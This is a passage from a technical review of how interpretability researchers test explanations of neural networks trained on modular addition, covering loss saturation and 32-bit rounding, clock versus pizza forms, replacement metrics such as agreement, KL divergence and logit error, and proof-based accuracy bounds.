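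Weight decay limits this growth, but the limit depends on ε, a small constant in Adam, the optimizer used in most of these experiments. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus ε. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trained transformers to add modulo 31 with three values of ε. They define a pair's margin as the correct logit minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of the wrong logits, so the loss is almost exactly e^(−margin).

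| ε | Test accuracy | Final margin | Corresponding loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 100.0% | 17.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.6% | 27.4 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 99.0% | 36.8 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The margin settles near ln(1/ε), as the theory predicts. A replacement with a loss of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would have about the same loss as the network trained with ε = 10⁻⁸, but about 200 million times the loss of the one trained with ε = 10⁻¹⁶. The ratio of the replacement's loss to the network's can therefore depend more on the optimizer than on the explanation.

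### Swapping the activation function

Accuracy and loss disagreed when He and colleagues swapped the activation function of their trained ReLU network (p = 23, 512 neurons) without changing its weights. The table gives their results for all 529 pairs, along with the loss recovered relative to a uniform guess (loss 3.14).

| Activation function | Accuracy | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
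| ReLU (original) | 100% | 1.194 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| \|x\| | 100% | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 | 100% |
| x⁴ | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.999% |
| e^x | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.98% |
| ln(1 + e^(2x)) | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 99.96% |
| x⁸ | 100% | 0.051 | 98.4% |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.891 | −24% |
| x | 4.1% | 4.246 | −35% |

The first seven functions give equally good accuracy, but their losses are very different. The loss with x⁸ is about four million times the loss with ReLU.

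Part of the difference comes from rescaling. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel across the network, so replacing ReLU with |x| roughly doubles the logits. That would lower the loss even though the network still does the addition in the same way.

The powers also change the shape of the logits. This network uses the same weights for a and b, so its logits follow the pizza form, with smaller peaks at 2a and 2b as well as the main peak at a + b. An activation of x^n with even n raises the extra factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| to the power n, which changes the height of the smaller peaks.

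Expanding the factor into waves gives the height of the peaks at the wrong answers. They are 1/3 as high as the main peak for ReLU and |x|, 1/2 for x², 2/3 for x⁴ and 4/5 for x⁸. These ratios assume evenly spread phases and equally common frequencies, which is close to what He and colleagues found. As the power rises, the wrong peaks get closer in height to the main peak but are never as high, so accuracy stays at 100% while the margin shrinks as a share of the main peak.

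The losses can't separate these two effects because each power also changes the overall size of the logits. Fitting a single scale s for each function would help, since any remaining difference in loss would come from the shape.

With the functions x and x³, accuracy is close to chance, but confident mistakes push the loss above that of a uniform guess. The function x has slightly higher accuracy than x³ but also a higher loss.

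He and colleagues conclude that the network needs an activation function with an even part, one that stays the same when its input changes sign. Accuracy is a good test of that claim but a poor test of whether one function is a faithful substitute for another.

### Losses near the limit of 32-bit arithmetic

The ReLU loss in the table, 1.194 × 10⁻⁸, is smaller than any nonzero loss that the usual 32-bit calculation can give for a single pair. That calculation can produce it only as an average that includes pairs whose loss is exactly zero.

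To avoid huge numbers, standard code subtracts the largest logit from every logit. If the network's answer is right, the correct answer's logit becomes 0, and its exponential is e⁰ = 1. The code then adds the exponentials of the wrong answers to that 1 and takes the logarithm of the total.

32-bit numbers just above 1 come in steps of 2⁻²³, so a pair's loss near zero can only be 0, 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, 2.38 × 10⁻⁷ and so on. When the wrong answers add less than half a step, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, to the softmax sum, the sum rounds to 1 and the loss is exactly 0. Prieto and colleagues named this softmax collapse.

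With only one wrong answer, a margin of 16 gives a true loss of 1.13 × 10⁻⁷, which the code rounds up to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. A margin of 17 gives a true loss of 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, which the code rounds to 0. Barron and colleagues put the threshold for rounding to 0 at 16.6, by their definition of the margin. With 112 equally bad wrong answers, that threshold corresponds to a lead of about 21.4 over each of them, not far above the transformer's 20.0.

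The figure from He and colleagues fits this account. If 53 of their 529 pairs had a loss of one step and the other 476 had a loss of 0, the average would be 1.194 × 10⁻⁸, exactly as reported. If each pair's total was rounded only once, the true average could be anywhere from 6 × 10⁻⁹ to 7 × 10⁻⁸. The losses of 0.000 for |x| and x² may also hide real differences.

Rounding like this would have distorted the results for Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The table shows what 32-bit code would report if every pair had the same loss:

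| Change to the network | Actual loss | Loss in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.38 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons replaced with polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.38 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits cut down to the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits replaced with the fitted formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The 3% increase from the polynomials disappears, the 70% reduction from keeping only the key frequencies becomes 50%, and the fitted formula seems to have no loss. In practice, losses vary between pairs, so some of these errors would average out, but not reliably.

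Barron and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues avoided the problem by converting to 64-bit numbers. The loss for a pair then rounds to zero only below about 10⁻¹⁶. Converting the logits just before calculating the loss is enough, because earlier rounding has little effect. An error of 0.00001 in a margin changes a small loss by only 0.001%.

Barron and colleagues solve the problem in 32-bit arithmetic. Their code sums the exponentials of the wrong answers separately and passes the total to log1p, a standard function that calculates ln(1 + x) accurately for tiny x. Because the code never adds the small total to 1, losses stay accurate down to about e⁻⁸⁸.

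Larger networks often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with much larger gaps between the numbers it can represent. In that format, standard code rounds a pair's loss to zero when it is below about 0.004. At p = 113, a replacement that recovered more than about 99.9% of the loss on every pair could therefore appear to recover all of it.

### When rounding changes the network

Rounding can also affect which network comes out of training. When the loss for a pair rounds to zero, the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit also becomes zero. To test the effects of this, Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted the training pairs whose loss had rounded to zero in each pass through the data.

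Accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, and earliest with 16-bit ones. When the researchers trained on only 40% of the pairs, it began before the networks had made any progress on held-out pairs.

Timing alone wouldn't prove that the collapse stopped generalization, so they also set the right answers' gradients to zero by hand, and generalization stopped in much the same way. When they replaced softmax with StableMax, a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially, the networks generalized without weight decay. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that rounding caused the failure to generalize.

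The collapse can also make the loss jump. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied slingshots, sudden spikes in training loss after a network has fitted its training data. During a collapse, the gradients for wrong answers remain but are tiny, so Adam divides its updates by smaller and smaller numbers. If the right answer's gradient then returns for a few examples, the next update is typically about 50 times larger than the one before and can push the loss back to the level of guessing. Converting only the logits to 64-bit numbers for the loss calculation removed the spikes.

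A spike in training loss can come with better test accuracy. Liu and colleagues found this at each spike when they trained networks on modular division. But when Barron and colleagues trained a network to calculate a² + b² modulo 97, a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With their corrected loss, the same network's test accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

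## Can a wrong or partial explanation score well?

Both wrong and partial explanations can score well. A formula made of waves that a network doesn't use can recover exactly as much loss as the right formula, and a formula that leaves out half of what a network does can give the correct answer for more pairs than the network does.

### Why would a replacement beat the original?

Several replacements lowered the loss of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which they took as support for their explanation. On this reading, the network computes with sine and cosine waves, and the rest is noise or leftover memorization that raises the loss. On a more critical reading, any replacement that adds correctly would score well. Since cos(w_k(a+b−c)) peaks at the right answer in any network, a low loss may come from trigonometry alone.

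The course of training supports the favourable reading, at least for half-trained networks. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorization (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (up to 9,400) and cleanup (up to 14,000), where an epoch is one pass through the training data. During circuit formation, the ordinary test loss stayed flat, but the loss with only the key frequencies began to fall, so those frequencies alone were already getting better at predicting held-out pairs. Over the same period, removing the key frequencies did more and more damage on the training pairs, so the network was relying less on memorization. During cleanup, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss dropped.

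It's less clear that any memorization is left in the finished network. Memorization helps with training pairs, so removing it should raise the training loss. Nanda and colleagues measured a loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ on held-out pairs, and Balcells measured 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ on all pairs. If both figures describe the same network and the same split, the training pairs had an average loss of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. When Balcells reduced the logits to their terms in a + b, the loss over all pairs fell to 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, so the training pairs can't have averaged more than 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. This lowered the training loss at least thirtyfold, which fits removing noise much better than removing memorization. The estimate is rough because the two sources' measurements disagree elsewhere. Reporting training and held-out loss separately for each replacement would settle the question.

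If the rest of the logits is noise, it should also differ from one trained network to the next. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 31, using different starting weights but the same training pairs. Waves in a + b − c explained 57% of the variance in the logits. The remainder had a correlation of only 0.235 between networks, and the researchers see little evidence in it of a second shared algorithm. But the correlation isn't zero, and the networks may have memorized some of the same training pairs in similar ways. Training them on different pairs would test that.

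### A formula with the wrong frequencies

Doubling every frequency in the fitted formula for the transformer's logits, while keeping its five coefficients, shows how little we can learn about a network from the loss. The key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 become 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, because at p = 113 a frequency k gives the same cosine as 113 − k. None of the new frequencies is a key frequency.

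A candidate s places from the right answer now gets the logit that the original formula gave to the candidate 2s places away. Because 113 is odd, this only reshuffles the logits among the wrong answers, so the loss on every pair stays the same. The wrong formula also has a loss of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ and recovers 100.000004% of the loss. But waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the wrong formula can explain at most the 5% of the variance in the logits that the fitted formula does not explain.

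Frequencies chosen at random often work too. McCracken and colleagues consider m random frequencies, each contributing a wave of height 1. They prove that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead above 10% of the maximum logit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that any nonzero frequencies will almost certainly work in wide enough ReLU networks with cosine weights and random phases.

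The result is very different if some learned parts are kept. Suppose you put waves with doubled frequencies into the neurons but keep the learned neuron-logit map, which still responds to the original frequencies. The logits become sums of cos(w_k(2(a+b) − c)), which peak at twice the right answer. The network would be right only when a + b is a multiple of 113, which happens for one pair in 113.

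A replacement's loss is stronger evidence when more of the learned network is still used to compute the answer from it. The loss with polynomials in place of 433 neurons is therefore better evidence for the Fourier account than the loss with the fitted formula, because the learned output weights still had to produce correct answers from the polynomials. This holds even though the polynomials raised the transformer's loss slightly and the formula lowered it. The best evidence for the formula is that it explains 95% of the variance. Similarly, the accuracy of Swaroop's rebuilt networks doesn't show that the original networks' answers depended on the same waves.

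### Half the variance and all the answers

Sager and colleagues' networks show how much a successful formula can leave out. The team compared ordinary training with a method that gives every first-layer neuron a learning signal of the same size. They then fitted waves in a + b − c to each network's logits, using only the training pairs for the accuracy test.

| Training method | Variance in logits explained | Network's test accuracy | Formula's test accuracy |
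|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Equal learning signals | 42% | 97.6% | 100% |

The formula's average margin was between 6.1 and 6.8, compared with about 5 for the networks on their training pairs. In the second row, the formula leaves out more than half of the variance and reproduces none of the network's mistakes, which affect about one in 40 held-out pairs. It is better at addition than that network but is quite a poor description of it.

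As a control, Sager and colleagues kept only some of the 15 possible frequencies in the first layer's weights, either the strongest ones or a random selection. With ordinary training, the eight strongest gave 97% accuracy and eight random ones gave 58%, so the choice of frequencies mattered. With equal learning signals, the 12 strongest gave 96% and 12 random ones gave 92%. An accuracy of 92% would look like good support for an explanation if one didn't know that random frequencies can reach it.

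### Clock or pizza?

An explanation with the right frequencies but the wrong formula can also score well. The clock and pizza forms differ only in the factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. Sager and colleagues made artificial logits from each form and fitted the other form to them. The wrong form explained 81% of the variance in both cases.

The 81% comes from the factor |cos|, which has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2 over all differences between a and b. Replacing it with a constant therefore keeps (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 8/π² ≈ 0.81 of the variance, so even a completely wrong choice between the two forms starts at 81%.

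Yip, Agrawal and colleagues ran into this problem with a trained network in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). Their one-layer transformer adds modulo 59 with 512 hidden neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). They fixed its attention to give a and b equal weight, so the attention heads can't multiply waves in a by waves in b, which the clock algorithm requires. The clock form still fitted the logits much better than the pizza form one would expect under this constraint.

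To find out why, they split ReLU into its two halves, x/2 and |x|/2, and looked at the logits that come from the absolute-value half alone. The first two rows of this table are the artificial logits, for comparison:

| Logits | Variance explained by clock form | Variance explained by pizza form |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial clock logits | 100% | 81% |
| Artificial pizza logits | 81% | 100% |
| Trained network | 98% | 86% |
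| Trained network, absolute-value half only | 85% | 99% |

The network's logits almost match those of a pure clock algorithm, while its absolute-value half almost matches a pure pizza algorithm. Both fits are accurate, but taking the 98% as evidence for the clock algorithm would lead to the wrong conclusion about how the network computes its answers.

### How a second wave hides the pizza

The difference comes from a smaller wave in each neuron's input. Yip and colleagues found that its frequency is almost always twice the neuron's main frequency. Neurons at k = 12 also have a wave at 24. Neurons at k = 22 have one at 15, because twice 22 is 44, which is equivalent to 59 − 44 = 15. If the main wave has phase φ, the smaller one has a phase of about 2φ plus half a turn.

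The neuron's output weights have a phase of about 2φ as well. The x/2 half of ReLU passes the smaller wave on unchanged, and because the phases match, its contributions add up across neurons instead of cancelling. The extra half turn makes them negative. For each key frequency, the logits are then roughly

[C |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| − D cos(w_k(a−b))] · cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

where C and D are positive numbers. The first term alone is the pizza form. It almost disappears when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which is exactly where the second term is largest.

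If D is 0.37 times C, this formula reproduces both of Yip and colleagues' fits closely. The clock form explains 98.5% of its variance, and the pizza form explains 86%. With C = 1, the factor in square brackets changes with the angle between a and b as follows:

| Angle between a and b | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza term | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Second term | −0.37 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
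| Total | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The pizza term varies between 0 and 1, but the total stays between 0.37 and 0.71. A clock has a constant factor, so the total looks more like a clock than the pizza term does.

The second term, −(D/2) [cos(w_k(2a−c)) + cos(w_k(2b−c))], also directly lowers the logits of the wrong answers 2a and 2b, where He and colleagues found that pizza networks have false peaks. At a ratio of 0.37, it removes about 87% of those peaks.

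Zhong and colleagues had already noticed the doubled frequencies in a similar network and named them "accompanying pizzas". They concluded that these waves play only a small part, because the network got 99.7% of pairs right with its three main circles alone and 16.7% with the three accompanying ones. (They also report 91.4% for the first six principal components of the embedding, which are apparently the same three main circles. If that figure is right, the accompanying waves matter more.)

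Accuracy was a poor guide here because the main frequencies are weak at different pairs of inputs. In Yip and colleagues' network, the pizza factor at k = 12 is 0.03 when a and b differ by 27. At the other three frequencies it is 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98, which is enough to produce the right answer. The accompanying waves can therefore alter the logits without changing many answers.

### Which tests separate the two forms?

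Zhong and colleagues separated the pizza and clock forms by keeping one circle of the embedding at a time, which also removes its accompanying wave. The pizza form then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock form about 75%. Overall accuracy with one circle was 32.8%, but the pattern of mistakes was more informative. Accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, whereas in a network with ordinary attention it didn't depend on a − b.

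They also defined a statistic called distance irrelevance. They took the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit over all pairs with the same a − b, averaged it over all values of a − b, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. Sager and colleagues got at least 0.976 for every network they checked, so their networks are not pizzas by this measure.

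Sager and colleagues also measured how much more variance the fit explains when the pizza form is added to the clock form. The gain was 19 percentage points for artificial pizza logits and at most 0.12 for their trained networks. But this test is less reliable for a network like Yip and colleagues'. With D at 0.37 times C, the formula above gives a gain of only 0.7 points, even though most of the signal comes from the pizza term. Distance irrelevance would still detect the pizza term, because the right answer's logit in that formula depends only on a − b.

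Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that clock and pizza networks use two versions of the same mechanism, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem finds a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 with remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10. A prime p can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, so each frequency instead narrows the answer to a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle. The right answer is the only candidate near the centre of every group.

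This account is compatible with Yip and colleagues' results because it describes the combined effect of the frequencies and allows different ways of computing each wave. But clock logits, pizza logits and mixtures of the two all fit the account, so you can't tell from a good fit which one a network has.

### What a fitted table leaves out

A replacement can also be accurate while skipping the step that needs explaining. Nanda and colleagues' fitted activation tables contain products of waves, and they would score the same whether attention or the ReLU produced those products. Yip and colleagues object that earlier work on these transformers treated the hidden layer as a black box, checking its outputs without explaining how the layer produces them.

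In their network, attention averages the embeddings of a and b. For a neuron with phase φ, this gives an input proportional to

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ).

The second factor contains half the angle of the sum, and the output needs the whole angle, so the hidden layer has to double it. No single neuron does this. Yip and colleagues describe the layer as carrying out numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase φ determines where the rectangle stands, its activation and output weight determine the height, and the overall size of its weights determines the width. The exact area is

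∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The angle doubles because the output phase is twice the input phase. The factor cos(w_k(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron, so it only scales the result, and its sign makes no difference to the area. That leaves the pizza form.

For a + b = c = 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons of equal width would give 0.785, twelve would give 0.715 and sixteen would give 0.693. In the trained network, the phases at k = 12 are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. That many evenly spaced neurons would have an error below 0.1%.

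The real errors are larger because the neurons aren't evenly spaced. Yip and colleagues measured them by running through all the inputs. They also proved an upper limit on the error directly from the weights, using the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2. Within a rectangle, the curve can't move away from the rectangle's height faster than that. They then added an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. These are the results for the absolute-value half of ReLU, as fractions of the average size of the integral:

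| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved upper limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 on the error would be useless, because assuming that the integral is always zero would do as well. All four limits are below 1, so the account explains part of the layer's behaviour without trying every input. But the limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. When neurons are too dense in one stretch and too sparse in the next, the errors partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to include this cancellation efficiently in the proof. Their account explains why the layer roughly doubles the angle, but not why its error is only 3% to 5%.

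They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random seeds, all trained long enough to get every pair right. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of these 100, 78 had output phases that closely followed the doubling rule at every key frequency, and 54 had phases that were roughly evenly spread. The actual error was below 0.1 for 82% of the key frequencies in these networks. The integration account fits most of the networks, but it fits some much less well than others, and these differences don't show up in accuracy because all the networks get every pair right.

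Other properties of a network can't affect its loss. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines a transformer with the same five key frequencies as Nanda and colleagues' main network. It lets a and b move continuously around their circles and measures how the circuit's output moves in response. If the network multiplied complex numbers exactly, turning one input by a small angle would turn the output by the same angle. The paper instead reports distortion and, in places, movement in the opposite direction. The network never receives inputs between whole numbers, so even a perfect score on all 12,769 pairs would not test how it behaves there.

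## Which other measures test completeness better?

Loss and accuracy measure how well a replacement predicts the right answers. A test of completeness has to check whether the replacement matches the original network's outputs, including the network's mistakes and the logits it gives to wrong answers.

### Comparing a replacement with the original network

The simplest comparison is answer agreement, the share of pairs for which the replacement and the original give the same answer. Palumbo and colleagues used it in their replaceability tests. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to judge parts of language models, and they count a copied mistake as a success. Agreement exposes replacements that add more accurately than the network. For example, Sager and colleagues' formula agrees with one group of their networks on 97.6% of held-out pairs, but on none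 of the pairs those networks got wrong. Agreement on the pairs a network gets wrong is a better test of completeness, so it's worth reporting separately.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also takes confidence into account. If P(c) is the probability that the original gives to candidate c, and Q(c) is the replacement's, the divergence for one pair is

Σ_c P(c) ln(P(c)/Q(c)),

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Each candidate counts in proportion to P(c), and Nanda and colleagues' transformer gives all the wrong answers together a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the replacement's probabilities for them were too small by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, that would add only about 0.00002 to the divergence. KL divergence therefore saturates in much the same way as loss.

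Logit error avoids this because it compares the raw scores before softmax. You can express it as the fraction of variance explained in the original logits, after subtracting each pair's mean logit from both networks' logits.

A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose a network that adds modulo 7 has the logits 20 cos(w_1(a+b−c)), and someone replaces them with 20 cos(w_2(a+b−c)), which has the wrong frequency. When the right answer is 2, the logits are:

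| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.5 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 12.5 | −4.5 | −18.0 | −18.0 |
| Replacement | −18.0 | −4.5 | 20.0 | −4.5 | −18.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Both rows contain the same seven numbers, so both have a loss of 0.001, and the replacement recovers 100% of the loss. Agreement is also 100%. The KL divergence is 0.018, about 1% of the value for a uniform guess. But the fraction of variance explained is −100%, lower than the score from setting every logit to zero.

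KL divergence would also detect the problem if one computed it over only the wrong answers, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The original then puts nearly all its probability on 1 and 3, while the replacement puts nearly all of its on 5 and 6, and the divergence rises to 16.9.

Logit error also has faults. Halving every logit changes no answers but lowers the fraction of variance explained to 75%, which is a reason to fit a single scale factor before measuring the error. Logit error can also miss rare failures, because at p = 113 it averages over 1.4 million logits, and errors that change a few answers barely affect the average.

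### Grading an explanation by what it can prove

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They grade the explanation by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and by how much computation the proof takes. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a bound close to that accuracy with much less computation.

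For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the proof has to use the values that would do the most damage, rather than zero or the average, as other researchers do. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Leaving out part of the network can therefore never improve the result, whereas Nanda and colleagues' replacements lowered the loss.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers without hidden neurons, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. These are three of the strategies:

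| What the proof checks | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| The same, but grouping numbers far below the largest | 70.2% | 2.1 × 10⁶ |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. The third proof uses more of the explanation and takes even less work, but the guarantee falls to 70.2% because the explanation only approximates the network.

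Some of the proofs that take less compute treat the attention scores as a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually tighter for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern. But even for the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

### From an idealized network to a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied this approach to networks much closer to the ones in modular addition. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and learn to combine two elements of a group. Modular addition is an example of this task, because the numbers 0 to p − 1 form a cyclic group under addition mod p. They mainly studied S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two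 elements means doing one rearrangement after the other.

Their proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation and the learned weights to build an idealized network.
2. Find a lower limit on the idealized network's margin for each pair.
3. For each pair, find an upper limit on how much the original's logits could reduce that margin. This is the largest difference between the two networks on any wrong answer, plus the amount by which the original's logit for the right answer falls short of the idealized one.
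4. Count the pairs for which the margin in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The original network must be right on all of them.

Here are some invented numbers for a network that adds modulo 113, with an idealized margin of 12 on every pair:

| Pair | Largest difference on a wrong answer | Shortfall on the right answer | Total | Lowest possible margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
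| (3, 40) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| (17, 90) | 6 | −1 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| (52, 8) | 9 | 4 | 13 | −1 | 3 |
| (71, 71) | 10 | 5 | 15 | −3 | −2 |

The network gets three of the four pairs right, but the proof guarantees only two, so the accuracy bound is 50%. The bound can be lower than the true accuracy but never higher.

This method rejects the wrong-frequency replacement from the modulo 7 example. The replacement's margin is 7.5, but its logits differ from the original's by up to 30.5 on a wrong answer, so the method guarantees none of the 49 pairs.

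Wu and colleagues also tried to prove limits on the loss but didn't get meaningful ones, and the invented numbers illustrate a possible reason. If the margin is at least m, the loss is at most ln(1 + 112e^(−m)), which gives limits of 1.12, 0.10, 5.72 and 7.72 for the four pairs. Their average is 3.7, not far below the loss of 4.73 from a uniform guess. A margin of 4 is enough to prove that an answer is right but not that its loss is low, and the loss on each unproven pair could be very high.

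### Half the networks pass

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with 128 neurons each on S5. According to their explanation, a network represents each rearrangement by how it permutes a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and has neurons for every pair of these vectors. An idealized network built this way has the same margin for every input, so running it once is enough for step 2.

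The accuracy bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, about three times faster than the 2.20 seconds for checking every input. (These times don't include finding the explanation for each network. An automated search did that, and the researchers ran it several times per network and kept the version with the best bound.)

The average bound over all 100 networks was only 50.4%, because most bounds were close to either 100% or 0%. The researchers found that 45 networks didn't fit the explanation. In some, the neurons didn't all project the vectors in the same direction, and these networks also tended to have higher losses and larger weights. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. The remaining 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7%, which is enough to produce the overall average by itself, so the bounds for the other 45 must have been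 practically zero. The 91.7% may slightly overstate how well the explanation works, since the researchers looked for these defects after seeing which networks had poor bounds.

Accuracy couldn't have revealed the defects, because the networks' average accuracy was 100%. Loss would have been little help in grading the explanation either, because in all 55 networks it fitted, the idealized version had a lower loss than the original and would have scored above 100% on loss recovered.

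For comparison, Wu and colleagues turned an earlier explanation by Stander and colleagues into a proof. In that explanation, each neuron's input weights are constant within certain blocks of rearrangements, called cosets. The bound was 0% for every network, even though the weights do show this pattern. The explanation doesn't specify the weights' values precisely enough, so the proof has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues add that their proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound as only weak evidence against it.

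Interventions can have the opposite weakness, as Wu and colleagues showed with modular addition. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation by altering their networks, and Wu and colleagues made the same changes to 128 networks that add modulo 53. The coset explanation can't be true of these, because a group with a prime number of elements has no suitable blocks. The results still went in the same direction:

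| Change | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Sign of one input's weights reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of both inputs' weights reversed | 100% | 99.69% |
| ReLU replaced with \|x\| | 100% | 99.88% |

A false explanation would have passed all these tests.

### How far do the proofs reach modular addition?

Wu and colleagues also obtained useful bounds for some networks trained on two other groups, S4 and A5, though the explanation didn't fit 48% of the S4 networks and 78% of the A5 networks. Their work on cyclic groups is only preliminary. They suggest that the networks may use the same algorithm with complex numbers, but they give no accuracy bound for modular addition.

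Other researchers have proved parts of what such a bound would need. Swaroop's proof that ideal waves can do modular addition with ReLU helps with the idealized margin in step 2. However, it guarantees perfect accuracy only as the number of neurons grows without limit, and it doesn't measure the distance to a trained network. Yip and colleagues' bounds on the numerical-integration error use trained weights, but they cover only the hidden layer, not the whole network's accuracy.

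The Fourier formulas make step 2 easy. With the clock form, every pair has the same margin, so one check is enough. With the pizza form, the margin depends only on the difference between a and b, and changing the sign of the difference has no effect, so 57 checks would cover all 12,769 pairs at p = 113.

Step 3 is harder, because comparing every logit directly would take as much computation as running the network on every pair. Wu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the overall size of the errors in the weights. They multiply the error in the output weights by the size of the activations, and the error in the activations by the size of the output weights. This takes little computation, but it assumes all the errors point in the most damaging direction.

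### Why small errors weaken a guarantee

Suppose each of 512 neurons adds an error of 0.01 to a logit. The total is typically about 0.23 if the signs are random, but 5.12 if they are all the same. With an idealized margin of 5, the network would almost certainly be right, but a worst-case proof couldn't guarantee it.

To use the smaller figure, the proof would have to show that the errors cancel. When the errors follow no known pattern, the quickest way to show this may be to add them up for every input, which the proof was meant to avoid.

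The problem grows when several matrices act one after another. Gross and colleagues studied networks in which the strongest pattern in the attention scores was about 620 times as large as the next, so they could simplify the combined scores with little error. But when they simplified each underlying matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

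The bound also depends on how cleverly someone writes the proof. One group of proofs simplified the path that bypasses the attention head and has almost no effect on the networks' answers. For the same networks and explanation, the average bound was 63% with one method of limiting the leftover error and 0.0003% with a cruder method.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones. Typical errors would probably give more realistic figures for modular addition too, but the figures would no longer be guarantees.

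### When the worse explanation gets the better score

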